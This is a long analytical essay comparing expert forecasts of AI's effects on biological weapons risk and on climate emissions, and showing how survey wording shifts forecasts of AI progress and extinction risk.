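Doubling novices' chance of technical success doubles the risk from novices but raises the total risk by only a sixth. The increase is larger if easier work leads more people to try, which Righetti's model allows for. It could be smaller than in the table, because people who succeed only with AI's help may be clumsier and easier to catch.

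Real forecasters seem to reason similarly. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, against 5% without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so it slightly more than doubled for a fivefold increase in the success rate. With a success rate of 50%, the median was 1.3%. Both forecasts are close to what we would expect if about a third of the risk were proportional to novices' success rate and AI left the rest unchanged.

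The number of people who intend harm is especially hard to estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). One of the five cases it published may have involved a state or military research group. These cases show that AI's users include skilled people as well as novices, but not how many people meant to cause harm or how many Anthropic failed to notice.

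A forecast of whether an epidemic passes 100,000 deaths also gives little indication of how bad it would be. Righetti's reviewers considered a further scenario in which AI could also help to identify more dangerous pathogens. The median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic that large rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%, while the estimate of expected deaths rose from 7,000 to 68,000 a year.

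### How much laboratory skill matters

Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons concerns the technical stage, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a chatbot that can draw on all the published science may not help a novice much.

In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI speeds up reading, design and planning, but expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Early experiments gave sceptics some support. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a trial by the research organisation RAND, which randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher than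 those made without it. An earlier exercise had concluded that AI would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet.

Those experiments used models that are now old and tested only plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they used AI. This weakens the claim that novices can't get expert knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they could carry out the physical work.

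*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) challenges the other half of the sceptics' case. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with preventing pandemics. They argue that sceptics overstate the barrier by treating all tacit knowledge as rare expertise. Some of it, they say, is expert judgement, which takes years to learn, but some is routine handwork, which people learn in days or weeks. They point to the many students and amateurs who learn basic laboratory skills.

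Those students usually have teachers, and learning separate techniques is easier than completing a long project. In the trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, most novices failed to finish the core tasks with or without AI. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right, with no second attempts. The chance of finishing is 11%, which supports the sceptics. But small improvements in AI's advice can still matter a great deal. If they raised the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of finishing would more than triple, to 35%.

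### An adviser or a system that does the work

The argument over tacit skill assumes that a person does the experiments and AI gives advice. If an AI system could plan a project and direct automated equipment, the novice's manual skill would matter less. AI might even cause harm that no person intended, and an estimate that multiplies by the number of people who intend harm would omit that risk.

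The 2025 survey's main scenario specified AI's score on a troubleshooting test but not how autonomously it could work. As with the economists' scenarios, some of the spread in the answers may therefore come from respondents picturing different kinds of AI, such as a very good chatbot or a system that runs a laboratory. Evaluators have started to test more autonomous AI directly. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by Lee, Worland and colleagues, assesses agents that use biological tools themselves.

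### What AI companies say

AI companies usually express their assessments in terms of thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the company promises safeguards if a model has or might have it. In 2025, Righetti notes, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The same year, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, and released the model under stricter safeguards.

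By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

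Such statements sound more alarming than a forecast of 0.3% a year but can be compatible with it. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new model would add half a percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills a million people. Its overall forecast would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. That is still 1,000 expected deaths a year, which amply justifies safeguards even though the company thinks an epidemic very unlikely. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold, but that Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

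A company's answer can also depend on how it words the threshold. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the first description and not the second. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on tests run by people, in which models failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. The decision assessed capability and did not estimate how often anyone would use it.

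Some arguments for precautions don't depend on a high forecast of risk. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants governments and companies to build several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make weapons becomes undeniable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% a year could agree, if the defences are cheap enough.

### The benefits these forecasts leave out

Like the tournament, these surveys don't measure AI's net effect on disease. Jetelina expects AI to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments and to help doctors diagnose patients, but the forecasts don't count the lives this would save from natural diseases. Yet *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that experts in the 2022 tournament thought a natural pathogen almost as likely as an engineered one to kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100.

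A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If such epidemics killed a million people on average, the increase would be 12,000. Someone who expected AI to prevent more disease deaths than that each year could accept the experts' forecast and still believe that AI would reduce deaths from disease overall.

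Safeguards can reduce AI's benefits along with its risks, because much of the same knowledge serves both. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The drop in the experts' forecast from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects the epidemics that safeguards might prevent, but not the medical research they might delay.

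## Expert judgement and models of AI's effect on climate

Forecasts of AI's effect on biological risk leave out the lives AI might save. Climate studies more often count both harms and benefits, but no published survey appears to have asked both climate researchers and AI researchers about AI's net effect on the climate. Any comparison therefore has to rely on models, one small consultation of experts and a survey question about electricity.

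The closest large surveys each cover half of the subject. In *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues asked 211 report authors from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, how likely four climate outcomes were. Most doubted that the world would meet the Paris targets for limiting warming, though they were more hopeful about net zero emissions. Their answers don't isolate AI's effect on the climate.

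*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, but the question covered benefits and risks of every kind. Someone who expected AI to cure diseases but raise emissions could have given the same answer as someone who expected it to stop global warming. O'Donovan and colleagues also chose not to ask for predictions, because they think predictions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

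### Adding up the emissions

AI's net effect on emissions has three parts:

net effect = emissions from computing − reductions AI enables + emissions from faster growth and rebound

Computing covers the electricity that data centres use and the emissions from making their equipment. Reductions come from uses such as running a power grid with less waste. Rebound is the extra consumption that follows when something gets cheaper, and it can involve unrelated purchases. When the MIT professor John Sterman asks executives how they would spend the money an electric car saves them, many mention a family trip to Disney World. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that the emissions from that trip can exceed those the car avoided.

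An invented example shows how easily AI's net effect on emissions can switch between a cut and an increase. Suppose the world would emit 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in 2035 without AI. Computing for AI adds 0.4 billion tonnes, and AI makes it possible to cut 1.2 billion elsewhere. AI also makes the economy 2% larger, and each extra 1% of output adds 0.5% to emissions, so growth adds another 0.4 billion.

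| Billion tonnes of CO₂ | Computing | Reductions | Growth and rebound | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | +0.4 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Economy 6% larger, not 2% | +0.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Firms make only half the reductions | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Economy 6% larger, but 1% more output adds only 0.2% to emissions | +0.4 | −1.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Either tripling AI's boost to the economy or halving its emissions reductions turns a climate benefit into a harm. Cleaner energy turns the faster-growth case back into a benefit. Doubling the emissions from computing, which get most of the headlines, would only bring the starting total to zero.

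Someone who expects very capable AI will probably forecast both larger emissions reductions and more growth, so optimism about AI doesn't determine whether they expect it to raise or lower emissions overall either. That depends on which forecast increases more.

### Emissions from computing

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the most widely used projections of data centres' electricity use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) projects that this use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Data centres' emissions would reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of the electricity sector's total.

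The agency's November outlook forecasts slightly higher electricity use in 2030, about 1,000 terawatt-hours, and a 70% rise in data centres' emissions by then (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Emissions per kilowatt-hour will vary a lot by place. By 2030, the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres, coal to supply nearly half for Chinese AI data centres, and renewables to supply around 70% for data centres in the European Union.

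Efficiency gains have not stopped AI's electricity demand from growing so far. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. More people are using AI, and tasks such as making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Some of this growth is rebound, since cheaper computing makes energy-intensive tasks affordable, but some would have happened anyway as AI improved.

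Company accounts can understate the emissions from computing. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a technology firm that planned to run a data centre on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not grow, so its other customers would need power from elsewhere on a grid where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of the electricity. The firm could report no emissions from the data centre even though total emissions had gone up.

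*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), by Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who heads the consultancy Koru Labs, examines AI's emissions alongside its possible climate benefits. Using the climate simulator En-ROADS, they estimate that AI and data centres will directly add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Even a fourfold drop in the energy AI needs would make a negligible difference to warming without new climate policy.

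### The electricity forecasts

Electricity is also the only part of the sum on which two professions have answered the same question. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected AI to use 15% of American electricity in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and the median AI specialist expected 19.5%. Neither group consisted of climate researchers, so these figures can't replace the missing survey.

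If all other US electricity use were the same in both forecasts, AI would use 37% more electricity in the specialists' forecast. The difference would have modest consequences for the climate. If those other uses came to 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, close to today's total, the gap would be about 260 terawatt-hours. Generating that much electricity from gas would emit roughly 100 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, and generating it from clean sources would emit much less.

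The same two groups' growth forecasts for that scenario make a larger difference to emissions. After five years, the economy would be 9% larger at the specialists' 5.3% annual growth than at the economists' 3.5%. American emissions are now just under 5 billion tonnes a year. If they rose half as fast as output, the faster growth would add over 200 million tonnes a year more than the slower growth would, about twice the effect of the electricity gap.

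Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have also changed by much more than the gap between the two professions' forecasts. The research firm BNEF expects data centres of all kinds to use about 12% of American electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW*. Its 2035 forecast of data centres' power demand grew about two and a half times in 15 months, and nearly half of the projected capacity is for AI. If AI's share of the electricity matched its share of the capacity, AI would use almost 10% of American electricity by 2035. The economists' forecast of 15% for 2050 therefore looks cautious for a world of rapid progress.

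Some computing researchers fear far larger emissions. *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) applies a model of servers' lifetime emissions to growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey. In the worst case, AI data centres would use up the world's entire CO₂ budget for 2040, and making the equipment would cause emissions of the same order as running it. Vanderbauwhede, who works on computing rather than climate, is warning about how much the industry might build, not forecasting how much it will.

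### Reductions against growth

The economist Nicholas Stern and co-authors make the best-known case that AI could cut emissions by more than it adds. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), they estimated that AI could speed up the spread of low-carbon technologies in power, transport and food enough to cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. (CO₂-equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, converted by their warming effect.) This cut would be nine to fifteen times what the IEA expects data centres to emit that year.

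This is an estimate of potential savings, and it assumes that people apply AI effectively in those sectors. Stern and co-authors compared the first two terms of the sum but left out much of the third. Scientific American (2025) points out that they may have underestimated the savings because they looked only at current uses of AI in three sectors, but also that they didn't consider how gains in efficiency could increase consumption.

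Ye, Tol and Wang included all three in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). They added AI to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. Nordhaus had also run the 1994 survey in which scientists and economists disagreed. In the modest scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and output per person grows by 2.1% a year late in the century, compared with 1.8% without AI. In the transformative scenario, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100.

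They report the computing and growth effects separately, and the reductions follow by subtraction:

| Billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2100 | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Wider economic change | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Reductions AI enables | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Net effect | +14.4 | +49.3 |

Modest AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and transformative AI adds 0.8°C.

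Ye and colleagues reach this result even though they assume that AI will save 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, midway between the estimate by Stern and co-authors and one from the IEA. The results have opposite signs largely because of the emissions that economic growth and a vast stock of computing equipment add over the rest of the century. To change the sign of Ye and colleagues' result, AI would have to make the world economy 28% less carbon-intensive in the modest future and 90% less in the transformative one. For 2050, the 90% cut is like going from Pakistan's carbon intensity to Sweden's.

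The hardest figure in the table to believe is the 40.4 billion tonnes that computing emits in 2100 in the transformative future. All human activity emits about that much today, whereas Sterman and Turliuk expect AI's direct emissions to add only about 0.1°C of warming in total. Ye and colleagues tie emissions to the amount of AI equipment, which grows enormously in the transformative future. They also assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that rises by 2.5% a year, from $6 a tonne in 2020 to only about $43 by 2100.

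Their model also limits AI's inventiveness. AI speeds up innovation across the economy and reduces carbon intensity up to a ceiling, but it doesn't make conventional emissions cuts any cheaper. An AI that doubled the world's growth rate would probably also find cheaper ways to make steel or store electricity.

Climate policy changes the results more than most assumptions about AI do. The climate costs of transformative AI cancel about a quarter of its economic gains when there is little climate policy, compared with 1.1% under the carbon tax that maximises welfare in the model.

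The IEA's figures do not settle whether AI will raise or lower the world's energy use. It estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption in 2035, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to using them. It also estimates that extra economic growth from AI would raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. After counting data centres, AI could still save energy overall if that increase is 1%, but not if it is 4%. The estimated effect of growth is fairly small because the IEA expects AI to expand mainly knowledge-based services in rich countries, which need less energy than factories do.

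In Sterman and Turliuk's simulations, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger. This increase is three times as large as the direct effect of computing. Many AI researchers would consider a 25% boost by 2100 disappointingly small.

### An expert consultation about 2040

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint, is the closest thing to a joint forecast by climate and AI experts. Its research team consulted 17 people, most of them from universities and research organisations and five from the private sector, including the technology industry. Ten took part throughout, two joined only the workshops and surveys, and five were only interviewed.

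Interviewers asked how AI might affect efforts to limit climate change, when each effect would arrive and how much it would matter. They also asked for the best and worst futures the experts could imagine for 2050. The team then turned the experts' judgements into low, median and high values, set at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. These are some of the estimates for AI's effects by 2040:

| | Low | Median | High |
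|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity used in 2024 | 3.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% |
| Cost of renewable energy | −1.7% | −16.3% | −40.2% |
| Cost of nuclear power | −0.65% | −7% | −18.5% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +11% | +55.3% |
| Demand for passenger transport | −16.3% | +21.8% | +80.7% |
| Demand for material goods | −16.1% | +27.5% | +86.5% |

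The experts disagreed widely even on whether AI would raise or lower demand for goods and travel. Their median estimate of AI's electricity use in 2030, about 1,400 terawatt-hours, is about 40% above the IEA's projection for all data centres. The published list gives each expert's type of employer but not their field, and the estimates are pooled, so readers can't tell whether the climate specialists and the technology specialists disagreed with each other.

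The team combined the values into four scenarios and ran them through an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, energy use and the climate. In "AI Flop", AI uses little electricity and leads to few inventions. In "Climate-misaligned AI", it uses a lot of electricity, 45% of it from dedicated fossil fuel plants, and barely lowers the cost of clean energy. "AI Race" and "Climate-aligned AI" assume the same large falls in the cost of renewables and nuclear power. But in "AI Race", AI also makes fossil fuels much easier to extract, people travel 81% more, and AI uses more than eight times as much electricity as in "Climate-aligned AI", where renewables supply all of AI's power.

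Across the scenarios in *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, total CO₂ emissions up to 2040 range from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it. If the world emitted 40 billion tonnes a year for 15 years, that would mean about 66 billion tonnes more or 8 billion fewer. Three years of savings at the lower end of the range in *Green and intelligent* would exceed the 8 billion tonnes saved in the best scenario. The figures aren't quite comparable, because *Green and intelligent* gives potential savings and the scenarios give net results, but the contrast shows how much of the optimistic figure could disappear once a model includes AI's other effects.

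The scenarios are illustrations without probabilities, so the lopsided range doesn't mean that harm is eight times as likely as benefit. The short horizon also makes AI's effect look worse, because cheap clean energy that arrives in 2035 has only five years to reduce the total.

### Emissions now, savings later

Sterman and Turliuk's argument centres on delay. AI is adding emissions today, while developers of a new technology have to take it from laboratory to pilot project, raise money, win over local communities and build supply chains before it cuts emissions on a large scale. They call the accumulated excess emissions a carbon debt. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* uses the same term for the emissions that pile up if companies build data centres faster than clean energy can supply them.

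Sterman and Turliuk write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality." If AI adds a billion tonnes of emissions a year for ten years and then saves a billion a year for the next ten, the totals balance after twenty years, but the planet has been slightly warmer throughout, and ice that melted during that time stays melted.

Delay alone doesn't make AI bad for the climate in the long run. If the savings in the example continued for another thirty years, they would far exceed the debt. Sterman accepts that AI might eventually save more emissions than it caused. The argument is strongest against people who use the promise of future savings to excuse emissions now, because only the emissions are certain.

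### What AI leaders and researchers expect

Leaders of AI companies have made sweeping claims about climate change but given few numbers. In the 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI listed fixing the climate among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. He acknowledged that social obstacles also hold back action on climate change, but thought AI-assisted research would make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many objections would disappear. Neither essay includes an emissions forecast that can be compared directly with the models.

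Companies' more concrete claims often rest on weak evidence. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for campaigners against fossil fuels, Joshi (2026) examined prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Most of the claims were about older, specialised systems, which use far less energy than the generative AI behind the boom in data centres. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot or similar tool had led to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions.

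A missing citation doesn't make a claim false, and Joshi writes as a critic of the industry. The finding also has little bearing on Altman's and Amodei's predictions, which are about what future systems will discover. But it weakens the case for treating a company's existing climate projects as evidence for those predictions.

AI researchers disagree about AI's effect on climate. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), written by AI researchers, argues that technical efficiency alone won't guarantee an environmental benefit, because business incentives, government and social norms also shape how people use AI. *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, by Luers, Koomey and colleagues, calls for scenarios of how AI could help or harm the climate. The group includes Microsoft scientists as well as energy and climate researchers. Some climate researchers also take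 rapid AI progress seriously. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* discusses how the profession should plan for AI that automates intellectual work.

### Invention or deployment?

Most of the available evidence suggests that the optimists and pessimists disagree more about how quickly the world will build and use AI's inventions than about what AI will invent. In the 2026 preprint, scenarios with equally large falls in the cost of clean energy differ widely in travel, fossil fuels and electricity use. Sterman also tested a specific invention by assuming that AI halves the cost of new nuclear plants. Walsh reports that the benefit to the climate was negligible. Nuclear power grew much faster, but it replaced renewables that developers would otherwise have built, as well as coal and gas.

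Slow replacement explains part of the pessimism. If AI produced a cheap, clean power plant in 2030, and owners replaced their old plants only when they wore out after 40 years, they would have replaced a quarter of them by 2040. Inventing the new plant two years earlier would raise that share to 30%, while replacing old plants twice as fast would raise it to half. The IEA sees similar friction in energy companies' use of existing AI. In its survey of these companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier.

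Amodei could reply that replacement is slow partly because clean technology isn't cheap enough. Owners wait for an old plant to wear out when its replacement costs about the same to run, but they might scrap it early if a new one cost a tenth as much. Halving the price of nuclear power doesn't test this. The experts' high estimate for renewables, a 40% fall in cost, doesn't test it well either, since solar electricity became more than 80% cheaper during the 2010s. But the experts may have meant a fall on top of any that would happen without AI.

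The climate studies also assume much less autonomous AI than many AI researchers do. None of them models AI that runs its own laboratories and directs robots to build solar farms, which would speed up both invention and construction. A climate researcher who accepted that premise might become much more hopeful, or might reply that solar farms built by robots would still need planning permission.

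A conditional survey like the economists' could separate the two disagreements. It would ask both professions to forecast emissions in 2050, assuming that AI had cut the cost of clean energy by 80% by 2035. Any remaining gap would more likely come from different beliefs about construction, politics and what people do with cheaper energy.

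## How the question changes the forecast

Even if climate researchers and AI researchers answered the same survey, their forecasts would depend on the wording of its questions. In experiments, changing only the wording has moved forecasts of AI by decades and forecasts of human extinction by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Every task or every occupation

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the survey, from October 2023, they asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 people when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. For each question, they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks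 and in 2116 for occupations.

The gap had already appeared in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and it appeared again in 2022.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The respondents put full automation of occupations decades later than full automation of tasks, though logically it should come no later. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, cuts, stitches and talks to patients. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of those. Full automation of occupations could even come first, since people do many things that aren't part of any job.

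Both definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption," so slow adoption should not explain the difference, though some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Others may have thought of a task as short and self-contained, and of a job as more than the sum of its tasks.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date for automating all occupations.

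The wording mattered much less for early dates. The forecast chance reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years.

The survey is dated because its respondents had seen only the AI that existed by October 2023. A newer round exists but may not be public. Grace wrote in July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. In January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, listed an October 2025 guide to its methods but no new results.

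Grace and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment that kept the event the same and changed only the form of the answer. They asked half the respondents how likely the event was within a fixed number of years, such as the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability, such as 50%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, while the second group said 17 years.

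That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. It's also larger than the 14-year gap in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between when AI experts and superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive. If one profession answered in years and another in probabilities, a reader comparing them could easily find a disagreement that came entirely from the form of the question.

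### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams notes that most of them were from Britain and the United States. When the organisers asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

The organisers then asked these people the question again in a different form. They first showed ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, and the AI figure was lower than their earlier answer by a factor of 600,000.

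The experiment added the examples and switched to odds at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples. Ezra Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked whatever number seemed to express it.

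The lower answers aren't obviously better. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both put the chance that asteroids and other non-human causes would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't also put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million, which is 600 times lower. But percentages can mislead too. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

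The public's original 2% lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, which raises the question of how solid those two figures are. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts. An institute employee, commenting under its announcement of the tournament results, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems right, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still be enormous.

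The effect on the gap between the groups depends on whether asking for odds lowers both groups' forecasts by the same factor. If it cut both a thousandfold, the experts' figure would still be eight times the superforecasters', though both would look far less alarming. If it cut the superforecasters' figure a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the experts would be slightly less worried, at 0.0003% against the superforecasters' 0.00038%.

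Rewording a question seems to matter less when the form of the answer stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction, or outcomes as bad as extinction, in four ways, each time asking for a percentage. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. The share was 47% when the question covered any extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI advances, and 51% when it covered only cases in which people failed to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely, but different people answered the two versions, and a difference that small could be chance.

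Researchers can test which form of question gets the most accurate answers by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some forms were producing more accurate answers than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point.

### Predicting a vote

The dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) concerned a subtler difference, between the probability of a scenario and the share of panelists expected to choose it. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on the panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the organisers had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so the 23% was a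 predicted share of votes.

A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 95% chance of winning the election, so a vote share and a probability can be far apart. Two hypothetical panellists show how this applies to LEAP:

| | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened | 95% | 80% |
| Share that would choose "rapid" if it didn't | 15% | 4% |
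| Average share, weighted by the chances | 23% | 23% |

Both answer 23%, but Dev thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as Cara does. Their answers match because they also disagree about the panel, which offsets their disagreement about AI.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem, and a blogger who writes as titotal set it out in detail. titotal pointed out that the best answer depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP scored by squared error, which rewards the weighted average, so Cara should say 23%. If the organisers had scored by absolute error, she would do best to say 15%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey. titotal suspected that many respondents had given their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing this.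 If others did the same, the published average mixes answers to two questions.

The institute accepted the correction and by early December 2025 had revised its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that there is no objective way to settle which scenario came true, so they needed something they could measure, such as a vote, to pay people for predicting well. Karger added that asking about other people's opinions is useful when a respondent is too stubborn to change their own.

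That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the organisers left out the simpler question of how likely each person thought the scenarios were. Adding that question was titotal's main suggestion. The tournament had collected people's own forecasts as well as their predictions of other people's, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed, but LEAP's question about the scenarios collected only the prediction.

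The problem probably did little practical damage. Karger said the criticism had no large effect on the report's results, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. When Karger and colleagues surveyed LEAP members in February 2026, the groups' median odds for rapid progress ranged from 15% to 23%, although opinions may have shifted by then.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes AI that can write a good literature review and robots that can unload a dishwasher. There was no option for less progress, so someone who expected AI to stall had to predict votes for "slow". Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, while one of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought it had already come true. People who interpret a scenario this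 differently can give the same forecast and mean different things by it.

### What each study measures

The main studies of AI's effects differ in much more than their wording:

| Study | Outcome | Horizon | Do benefits count? | Policy response | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: survey by Karger and colleagues | US growth, jobs and incomes | 2030 and 2050 | Yes, if they affect the economic figures | Whatever respondents expect | Respondents' own view, then three stated levels of ability |
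| AI researchers: Grace and colleagues | Date when machines can do all tasks or jobs | Open | No, though another question weighs good outcomes against bad | Left out, since the question is about feasibility | AI's ability is the outcome |
| Existential-risk experts: the 2022 tournament | Human extinction or mass death | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No | Whatever respondents expect | Cause of the deaths |
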